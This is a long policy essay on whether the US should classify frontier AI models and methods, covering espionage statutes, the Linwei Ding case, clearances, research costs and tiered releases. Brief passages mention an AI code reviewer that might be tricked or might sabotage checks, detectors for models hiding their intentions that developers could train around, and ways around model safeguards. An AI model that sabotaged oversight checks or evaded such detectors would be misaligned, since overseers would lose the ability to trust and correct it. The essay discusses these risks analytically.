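A statute that defined secrets by subject would still cover the method. Export law already defines controlled technical information this way, and Just Security explains that the definitions apply whether a person or a model produced the information. In the Law Reform Institute's tests, models from four leading American developers all produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one military category. An expert usually needs hours to decide whether something is controlled, and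 the agents may produce hundreds of results a night. If an agent produced the method overnight and it was "born secret" (classified from the moment it was created), the company would be storing it on an unapproved computer before any employee had read it.

A workable law would therefore start the duty when a person recognises the method or the government gives notice. Article IX of the draft agreement requires countries to provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Scher also suggests having an AI system review companies' code and flag new training algorithms, though he warns that someone might trick the reviewer or that it might sabotage the checks. A reviewer that applied a secret guide would have to contain the guide, so the government would presumably need to classify the reviewer as well.

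### Secret criteria

If a published guide classifies a model as Secret when it can break into a certain kind of network, a foreign agency learns what American officials fear and perhaps what they can detect. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. But if the threshold is secret, a researcher without a clearance can't tell whether she is about to break the law.

The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 already raises this problem in a milder form. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but points out that even a model's own developers may not learn the threshold if they lack clearances. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed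 a draft of the wider framework. Open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Because that scheme is voluntary, a company that guesses wrong doesn't automatically break the law, but the same mistake could be a crime under a secrecy act.

The government could partly solve this problem by publishing the subjects and a rough compute threshold for reporting, while keeping the exact test tasks secret. It could then punish people only for failing to report or for disobeying a written notice, so nobody would go to prison for misjudging criteria they couldn't see. This would work fairly well for models, but for methods it would mean reporting a great deal of ordinary research, because no simple public number separates important ideas from minor ones.

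The government could also let researchers ask in advance whether a result was classified, but its answers would gradually reveal the threshold. Suppose a company submits a version of its model that scores in the middle of the possible range, learns whether that score is above or below the threshold, and then submits another version that scores in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Real tests are noisier, and officials could limit the number of questions. Even so, a large developer that regularly submitted models would soon know roughly where the threshold was, while a university researcher with one paper would not.

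## What criminal penalties would add, and what secrecy would not prevent

Stealing an AI company's secrets is already a crime, and stealing them for a foreign government is a more serious one. Advocates of secrecy often say that only the government can threaten leakers with prison, but a secrecy law would add something only if it deterred people whom the existing offences miss, or made leaks harder in some other way. It would also do nothing about rivals who catch up without breaking American law.

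### The offences compared

American law has no single offence that covers all disclosures of secrets. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes a patchwork of statutes whose application depends on what the information is, who disclosed it and why. The table compares the offences that matter most for AI. The first two concern trade secrets, the next two come from the Espionage Act of 1917, and the last comes from the Atomic Energy Act.

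| Offence | Conduct | What the accused must know or intend | Longest prison term | Does a leak to the press count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft | Taking, copying or passing on a trade secret, or knowingly receiving a stolen one | That someone other than the owner will benefit economically and the owner will suffer | 10 years | Usually not |
| Economic espionage | The same acts | That they will benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years | Usually not |
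| Disclosing national defence information | Giving it to someone not entitled to it, or keeping it without authority | Wilfulness and, if the information isn't in a document, reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years | Yes |
| Spying for a foreign government | Delivering national defence information to that government | Intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, with the death penalty in some cases | Usually not |
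| Communicating Restricted Data | Giving it to any other person | Reason to believe someone will use it to harm the United States or help a foreign nation; the higher penalty requires intent to do either | 10 years, or life | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the mental element |

The nuclear penalties come from the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, which does not cover every knowing disclosure. A contractor who knowingly tells an uncleared friend about a bomb component, with no reason to think the disclosure will help a foreign country, commits a lesser offence that carries only a fine.

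The Espionage Act doesn't require information to be marked as classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court called national defence a "generic concept of broad connotations". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the weights of a frontier model already count as national defence information. However, courts have usually asked whether the government itself kept the information closely held, so a case about a private company's secret would be new. Classification would help the prosecutor, because judges tend to defer to the executive on what relates to national defence.

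### Who would face a new threat

Suppose an engineer thinks her company's new model is dangerous and gives a newspaper details of how the company trained it. The company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, but prosecutors would struggle to convict her of trade secret theft because she didn't intend anyone to profit from the leak. If the details were classified, she could go to prison for ten years. Her motives probably wouldn't be a defense, since according to Mulligan and Elsea no court has acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure.

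The change would be much smaller for an engineer who sold the same details to China. He already risks 10 years in prison, or 15 if prosecutors can prove he meant to help the Chinese government. In 2022 a federal judge used existing law to sentence Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology from American companies, to 20 years. Probably few people would accept that risk but refuse to risk a life sentence. The new penalties would therefore fall mostly on people who talk to journalists, friends and other researchers, although most advocates of secrecy worry chiefly about spies.

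Their best reply is that spies also learn from casual talk. Aschenbrenner worried about researchers discussing methods at parties, and trade secret law is poorly suited to that because a careless conversation isn't theft. Classification would give those researchers a strong reason to keep quiet. It would also add controls that apply before anyone leaks, including a duty to report suspicious foreign contacts and background investigations that draw on government files companies can't search, such as the CIA's records.

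### What the Ding case shows

The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied code into his notes and turned it into PDFs, is the best test so far of how existing law works for AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described the chips, networks and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. During that year, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

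In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade secret theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme until later in 2023. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

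The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So far, his conviction under existing law covers the copying but not the alleged link to the Chinese state.

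A secrecy statute modelled on the nuclear one might have closed part of that gap. Prosecutors would only have had to show that Ding had reason to believe the data would give an advantage to a foreign "nation", and an advantage to Chinese companies might count. But the nuclear offence punishes people for communicating data, whereas Ding's trade secret convictions rest on his taking it. Prosecutors would have needed to prove what he told people in China, which is harder than producing a log of his uploads. A charge of keeping national defence information without authority would avoid the need to prove communication, if a court accepted that Google's computer designs were national defence information.

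The sentence was also far below the existing maximum. The standard range was zero to six months, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. In an earlier case, an engineer who took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom before joining a Chinese start-up got eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. If these sentences are too short to deter anyone, the obvious remedy is to raise the sentencing range for stealing this kind of technology, which would not require classifying anything.

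Longer prison sentences wouldn't have helped Google catch Ding any sooner. He had been copying files for months before his first trip to meet Rongshu's investors, and he had an intern scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Google could have raised that chance by watching for large uploads and checking who was in the building.

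American courts also have trouble reaching the foreign buyer. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the charges again, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. A secrecy law would have the same weakness. In October the State Department instead used a 2023 law on trade secret theft to sanction Zhisuan and four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions don't require a conviction, and they would work equally well whether the stolen files were classified or merely confidential.

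### Why so few leaks reach a courtroom

Officials often complain about leaks but rarely prosecute them. Mulligan and Elsea describe a selection of 16 prosecutions from the Pentagon Papers leak in 1971 to 2023, and the full number is also small. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked information, but the Congressional Research Service notes that journalists can still be jailed for refusing to name a source to a grand jury.

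Investigators often can't find a leaker because hundreds of people may have read the same document. Officials also leak deliberately to shape the news, which makes it awkward to prosecute everyone who does it. Prosecuting a leaker also confirms to foreign governments that the leaked information was genuine.

The trial may then reveal more than the leak did, because a defendant has a right to answer the secret evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let the government replace a secret document with an unclassified summary, but only if the defendant can still defend himself fairly. Otherwise, the government may have to choose between disclosing the document and dropping the charge. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former NSA official who had talked to a newspaper, with ten felonies. A year later, they withdrew several exhibits rather than show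 them in court, and the case ended with Drake pleading guilty to a misdemeanour and serving no time in prison.

A trial over stolen weights would be fairly manageable, since the jury wouldn't need to see them. But if the secret was a training method, the defence would argue that it was already public. To answer that, expert witnesses would have to compare the method with published papers step by step, and in doing so would explain how to use it. Ordinary trade secret trials have a milder form of this problem, and judges there can seal evidence too. Ding's lawyers relied heavily on the argument that his documents weren't trade secrets. Under a secrecy statute, prosecutors might not have to argue about commercial value, but they would have to argue about national security instead.

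### Leaks, spies and break-ins

A secrecy rule would probably slow leaks by insiders, because fewer people would know each secret and they would be more afraid to talk about it. It wouldn't stop them altogether, because the people behind the largest recent leaks had clearances. Edward Snowden copied NSA files as a contractor, and Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. AI Frontiers reports that after Snowden's leak, the NSA began requiring two people to approve risky tasks and treating every employee as a possible threat. AI companies could adopt both practices without a statute.

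Recruited spies are harder to stop, because their handlers help them avoid detection and may threaten their families. Vetting should screen out some of them, and compartments limit what the rest can take. A spy at a company that divides its methods among dozens of separate teams would get less than one who could read everything in a shared code repository. The rule would also slow this kind of spying, though nobody has measured by how much.

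Classifying a model would not deter a hacker at a foreign intelligence agency from stealing it remotely, because he never comes within reach of American police. Classified material must stay on approved networks, and cutting those off from the internet would make his job much harder. But Congress could impose the same security rules without making the information secret. Isolation also stops a company from selling the model online. Sella Nevo, the RAND researcher, told AI Frontiers that there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. He contrasted this with encryption keys, which people can use a hundred million times without revealing them.

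### Distillation, papers and rediscovery

A secrecy rule for weights or methods would not prevent distillation if the company kept selling the model, because a foreign developer would be training its own model on answers the company had sold it. Companies can limit this by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. The government could stop it only by taking the product off the public market, a much more drastic step than classifying its weights.

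Published research is the one channel that a secrecy statute could mostly close within the United States, if it survived a First Amendment challenge. But American law can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris from publishing, and nobody can withdraw the papers that are already out. If Chinese companies kept publishing while American ones stopped, American researchers would gain from the imbalance, though the Chinese government could end it by imposing secrecy of its own.

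Secrecy is least able to affect independent rediscovery, which may be an important channel. The best evidence is a 2025 estimate by Peter Barnett, cited by Scher, that about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Measured by total computation, the limit is about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s would complete in less than four days at a typical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

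The figure covers only two models and counts small and major improvements equally, so the half that took more computing may contain most of what matters. Some of the most important methods help by different amounts at different scales, so someone rediscovering one may find the idea with little computing but need a far larger experiment to learn that it's worth using. The estimate also doesn't account for skill. Scher calls the skills needed to advance the frontier rare and puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. That group is small, but large enough for two people in it to have the same idea, and AI systems that can do research would enlarge it.

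Criminal penalties might still discourage people from trying to rediscover secret findings. Scher guesses informally that criminalising frontier AI research would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. But he is describing an international agreement that would make the research itself illegal and shameful nearly everywhere. An American secrecy law would let the research continue at home and wouldn't apply abroad, so its effect on rediscovery would be far smaller.

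### What Soviet spies took and what secrecy delayed

The Manhattan Project had most of the protections that advocates want for AI. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the authorities investigated their backgrounds. Staff at Los Alamos lived on site and had to report contacts outside their normal circles, according to AI Frontiers.

Soviet intelligence still had at least three sources there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at 18, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied more information. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The test surprised American analysts, who had thought 1953 the most likely date. Fuchs confessed and went to prison in Britain. Hall never faced charges, because the main evidence against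 him came from decoded Soviet telegrams, and the government didn't want to reveal in court that it could read them.

However, the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that espionage saved the Soviet Union only one or two years. Even with a drawing of the bomb, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. In 1951 they also tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that they could soon have built a bomb without Fuchs's help.

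The hydrogen bomb gives mixed evidence on whether secrecy delayed countries that had less help from spies. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968, partly because its physicists were slow to find the central idea and partly because its leaders took years to make the weapon a priority. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, in 1967. So secrecy can probably delay a capable country by several years, but it may delay a determined one much less.

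A stolen training recipe resembles what Fuchs passed on, because the thief still has to build the model. Stolen weights are more like a working bomb that the thief can easily copy. The nuclear record therefore suggests that losing a recipe would save a rival some time, but it gives little reassurance about losing weights.

### Whether a few months matter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If these figures are right, a spy who steals the weights of a model already on sale gains only a few months over someone who waits for an equally good open-weight model.

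Both estimates may understate the gap. They compare released models, but a company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, and stealing that model would gain a rival more. Some developers of open models also train them towards well-known tests, which can make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use. The figures also don't explain why the gap is so short. If rivals catch up mainly through leaks, secrecy could lengthen the gap a good deal, but if they catch up through distillation and their own research, secrecy would change it very little.

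Proponents reply that even a few months' lead may be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, after which four months could bring as much progress as years did before. Without that acceleration, a four-month lead is a modest advantage. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a rival four months behind could catch up by using about 44 per cent more computing. American chip controls are meant to make that extra computing hard to get, and if they work, a short lead in methods would matter more.

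The case for delaying the spread of AI hacking skills doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. A bank or hospital can use four to seven months to repair the flaws a new model finds, before criminals get an open model that can find them too. But Anthropic's limited release of Mythos has already given defenders some of that time without classification.

To widen the American lead, secrecy about research methods also has to delay rivals more than it delays American companies. Aschenbrenner imagined security that slowed American research by 10 per cent. Over two years, American companies would lose about 2.4 months of progress, so secrecy would have to set rivals back by more than that.

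## Effects on research, staff and public knowledge

Nobody has measured how much classification would slow AI research. But there is a long record of how it slowed other sciences, and recent figures on clearances and staff give some idea of who could keep working. The effect would also depend on how much the leading AI companies publish now, which is less than before.

### Compartments and lost criticism

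Suppose one team at an AI company spends six weeks and $5 million of computing time discovering that a promising change makes large models unstable. Today, an engineer on another team might hear about it over lunch. If the government classified the company's methods and divided them into compartments, nobody could tell her unless she had a need to know, and the first team might not realise she was planning the same experiment.

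Quist counts duplicated work like this among the main harms of classification. He also writes that in open fields, a few well-connected people in a laboratory talk to outsiders and pass on what they learn to their colleagues, whereas in classified fields information travels mostly in written reports and nobody seems to play that role. He cites Eric von Hippel's finding that engineers at rival companies often help each other with technical problems, as long as the help isn't crucial and they expect some in return. The party conversations that worry Aschenbrenner presumably help American companies in the same way.

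Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes. As Quist points out, the people allowed to read a classified report may not include anyone expert enough to criticise it. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a gun-control system for its warships in secret. Partly because of the secrecy, it picked an inferior system and suffered badly for it at the Battle of Jutland.

The loss of criticism would probably harm AI safety research more than work on capabilities. Engineers soon notice when a training method doesn't work, because it produces a worse model. If they wrongly believe that a model is safe, they may not find out until it does something dangerous.

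The best counterexample to the claim that secrecy harms research is the Manhattan Project, which produced excellent results despite strict compartmentalisation. Quist attributes this to the project employing most of the world's leading experts in the field, who could criticise each other's work internally. A single national AI project might be able to do the same, but several competing companies, each keeping its own secrets, probably would not.

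Secrecy probably delayed the American atomic bomb project for a significant time. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of a British report on whether a bomb was feasible, and the physicist Gregory Breit was similarly secretive about research on fast neutrons. Meanwhile, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing papers on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. Chinese researchers could draw a similar conclusion if American AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one line of work.

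### Waiting for a clearance

Contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to the latest 2026 figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. In Top Secret cases, the investigation took 97 days and the decision another 126. At the pace of improvement Aschenbrenner assumed, the computing power needed for a given AI result would roughly halve during the 243-day wait.

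Other official figures are much lower because they cover different steps or groups of people. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones, but this covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives a government-wide average of 205 days for the whole Top Secret process. Such averages include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains, so they are a poor guide to how long an AI company would wait.

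The delay wouldn't have to stop all work. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80 per cent of the workers the government vets can start before the final decision, although the data are incomplete and many of those jobs involve no secrets. Congress could also let existing staff keep using their own methods while they waited. AI companies wouldn't overwhelm the system either, since submitting 10,000 people for vetting at once would add about 7 per cent to the 152,000 investigations already pending.

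### Researchers who couldn't get one

The government normally gives clearances only to American citizens. It can make exceptions for foreigners with rare skills, but usually not for Top Secret material. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic exempted permanent residents, so classification would shut out more people than that order did.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of non-citizens at the leading AI companies. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31 per cent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 per cent in China. More than two-thirds had therefore earned it abroad, which is close to Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of up to 70 per cent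 for technical staff at the leading companies. But a first degree doesn't show citizenship, many of these researchers will have become American citizens since, and the sample includes universities.

About half of all researchers at NeurIPS in 2025, not just those working in America, had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. The share who had begun in America fell from 20 to 12 per cent over the same period. American companies that could hire only citizens would draw on a shrinking share of the world's talent.

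Some advocates of secrecy intend it partly to keep Chinese researchers away from the best methods, because a foreign intelligence agency can threaten their relatives. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. An advocate could argue that one such departure justifies strict vetting. But barring the non-citizens among the 87 who stayed from the most interesting work would give them a reason to leave too, and they would take what they knew with them.

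The United States has lost a scientist over security concerns before. In 1950 it revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, over alleged communist links. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. The Manhattan Project was more flexible about nationality. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

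Secrecy can put off citizens as well. Quist quotes a 1970 Defense Department report which found that laboratories doing highly classified work had growing trouble recruiting the most brilliant people, who want recognition from their peers. AI companies already hire excellent researchers while limiting what they can publish, so high pay and plenty of computing power may make up for the lost recognition. It is harder to guess whether they would also make up for a lifelong duty of silence enforced by the threat of prison.

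### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

American officials had a similar argument about university science in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union was collecting American technology for military use. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's 1982 report, known as the Corson report, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy, reasoning that the country's strength depended on research that openness helped.

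The finding about universities is fairly weak evidence for AI. A Soviet engineer in 1982 usually needed a lot more work to turn a physics paper into a weapon, whereas a group at Berkeley could use DeepSeek's published method almost immediately. The argument for accomplishment applies better to AI, since a country with more chips can get more out of any published idea. Aschenbrenner would answer that better methods also let China manage with fewer chips.

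The right policy may depend on how soon the contest will be decided. In 1945 the Tolman committee, which advised on releasing the Manhattan Project's research, thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years. But in a passage Quist quotes, it warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can accept that damage much more easily than someone who expects decades of competition.

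President Reagan cited the Corson study in National Security Decision Directive 189, which the White House published as *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the research, and should decide this before awarding the grant. Other restrictions need a basis in statute.

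The Pentagon reaffirmed the directive in 2010, but the National Academies think a newer category, "controlled unclassified information", has made the directive's distinctions less clear. According to AAU, an association of research universities, Congress also used the defence acts for 2025 and 2026 to limit Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed institutions.

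The directive would give AI companies little protection. It covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A professor with a federal grant to study how neural networks learn could invoke it, but an engineer improving OpenAI's next model could not. A President could also replace it without asking Congress.

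### When publication helps defenders

Corson's panel was worried about a rival state, but publication can also help criminals and terrorists, or the people trying to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which side gains more. For both attackers and defenders, it considers whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, it also considers whether a good defence exists and how easily it would spread.

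Disclosing a software flaw usually does more good than harm, because attackers may well find the flaw by themselves, programmers can often write a repair within weeks, and computers install it automatically. It therefore makes sense to warn the software's maker first and the public later. Disclosure is harder to justify for locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since the blueprint of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

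Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can issue an update to stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. But they deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't by itself justify secrecy.

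They add that publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. In AI, who benefits depends on what a company publishes. A criminal gang can use a frontier model's weights but can't do much with its training recipe, because it can't afford the training. The best Chinese laboratories might rediscover the recipe themselves. Keeping the recipe secret would therefore mainly hold back the laboratories and governments in between, while keeping the weights secret would hold back almost everyone.

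### Software flaws, safety research and tests

AI has changed the software case since 2020. The people who repair software often can't keep up with the reports of flaws they already get, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), and models like Mythos are likely to produce many more. When repairs take longer, there is more reason to delay telling the public. But open-weight models may soon find the same flaws, so there is also more reason to tell the repairers quickly, and classification would keep many of them from being told.

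Most safety research favours defenders. If a researcher finds a way to tell when a model is hiding what it intends to do, every developer can use it, while a criminal gains very little. But a careless or hostile developer could train a model to get past the detector. Something similar happened with Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news. Articles that got past its detection system were harder to catch afterwards unless researchers retrained the system on many new examples. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by publishing how a detector works but keeping the exact version private.

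Whether to publish ways around a model's safeguards is harder to decide. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can fix it for everyone at once, so a short delay before publication is enough. Anthropic did roughly this with the Amazon technique. But nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a technique that works on them may help attackers for as long as those copies are in use.

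The exact questions in an evaluation may have to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide how testers chose the tasks, what tools they gave the model or how many attempts they allowed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers admit many of their tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and that the results depend on the software around the model. Outside experts need to see the method to judge how much this matters, and an attacker would seldom learn anything from it.

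### What the leading companies still publish

Proponents of secrecy reasonably reply to much of this that the most valuable AI research is already secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report that left out the model's size, design and training method. At NeurIPS 2025, researchers from Qwen (the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba), Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers, according to AI World. None came from a leading American AI company, although three papers are a tiny sample. If the government classified only weights and unpublished training methods, scientific journals would lose very little at first.

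The reply is less convincing over several years. A company that withholds a method can publish it once it has lost its commercial value, but it would need the government's permission to do so if the method were classified.

The companies also still publish a good deal about what their models can do and how they fail. A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether the model acts as its makers intend. Companies also publish research papers, including the four on cryptography that Anthropic released in November 2026.

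Outsiders can use this openness to correct a company. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the product sent requests it flagged as possible distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected that this misled people and would hamper open research. Two days later, according to the Stimson Center, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. If the safeguard had been classified, outsiders might never have known about it, and Anthropic's staff couldn't have discussed it with them.

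Companies let independent testers examine some models, but they choose how much access to give. RUSI found no shared understanding of how much is enough, and the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A secrecy law could in principle guarantee cleared testers full access. But the testers would lose the freedom to publish their findings, and most of those who weren't American citizens would have to stop testing.

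The classification guide could exempt system cards, safety papers and test methods, but companies would still have to check each document for classified details before releasing it. An employee might go to prison for leaving in a classified paragraph but would face no penalty for cutting an unclassified one, so companies would probably cut more than the guide required.

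## Classified top models with later commercial releases

One design would classify only the most capable models and let companies sell weaker or older ones. The armed forces and a few cleared organisations would use the newest model, and the public would get it, or something like it, after a delay. This is milder than permanently classifying every frontier model, which would take the best AI products off the market, and few advocates of secrecy want that.

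### The tiers and who moves a model between them

Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated except for a little public disclosure, which might let outside groups monitor them. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to disclose more and put the models through safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy over the weights and any new methods. For high-risk models, whose existence could be a state secret, the government would also audit the data centres, and staff would need clearances and continuous security training. Arnold thinks this would leave the vast majority of AI development alone.

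His White House task force would decide where to draw the lines between tiers. But he gives no rule for moving a model down a tier and doesn't say who would decide. A model that looks alarming in 2027 may be unremarkable by 2029, and without such a rule it could stay secret even after companies start selling better ones.

Aschenbrenner expects a similar result, but in his account commercial use depends on timing instead of risk. In *Situational Awareness*, the government project comes first, and companies turn to civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", while military uses stay with the government. In a footnote, he expects companies to publish the weights of models a couple of years behind the frontier. He doesn't say who would declare the peril over, and a government in a long contest with China might never do so.

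Others have proposed tiers without state secrecy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the most capable systems behind hosted services, with identity checks, logs and access that the provider can withdraw. Unlike Arnold's tiers, it also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) would give network defenders priority, including a larger share of scarce computing power, and would use trusted security firms to pass the benefits on to organisations that don't use the model directly.

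### What Anthropic and OpenAI did without classification

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of network defenders and software makers, and said it hoped to make similar abilities available to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. Separate AI systems check each request to Fable and send most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

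Anthropic has since loosened the limits one function at a time. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that the public version can now look for software vulnerabilities, but that the safeguards still redirect requests for code that exploits them. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, all of whom then belonged to American organisations.

OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra, which it also released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write sample exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders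 in its Daybreak programme.

These restrictions don't make Mythos or Astra a state secret. Partners need the company's approval but not a security clearance, and an employee who describes the model too freely isn't disclosing classified information. Both companies have also announced what the restricted versions can do, so the public has a rough idea of the capabilities being withheld.

The government couldn't copy Anthropic's arrangement for classified models. Fable uses the same model that Anthropic restricts under the name Mythos, so the weights have to be on servers that handle public requests, where classified weights couldn't be kept. A company whose best model was classified would therefore need a separate model to sell, which would be weaker or older.

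Officials have also delayed a commercial release without classifying the model. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the government was approving access case by case, and that Sam Altman hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks. He told staff this was "not our preferred long-term model". The Center for American Progress argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic under the June export order.

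### How long the secret would last

Suppose the government classifies an American company's model on the day the company finishes it, and allows the company to sell it L months later. If foreign rivals build an equally capable model F months after the classification, the government and its cleared partners have the capability to themselves for L or F months, whichever is shorter.

*After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, puts Chinese AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. This example uses seven months for F. If L is four months, the government has the model to itself for that time, and the company then has three months in which no foreign competitor can match it.

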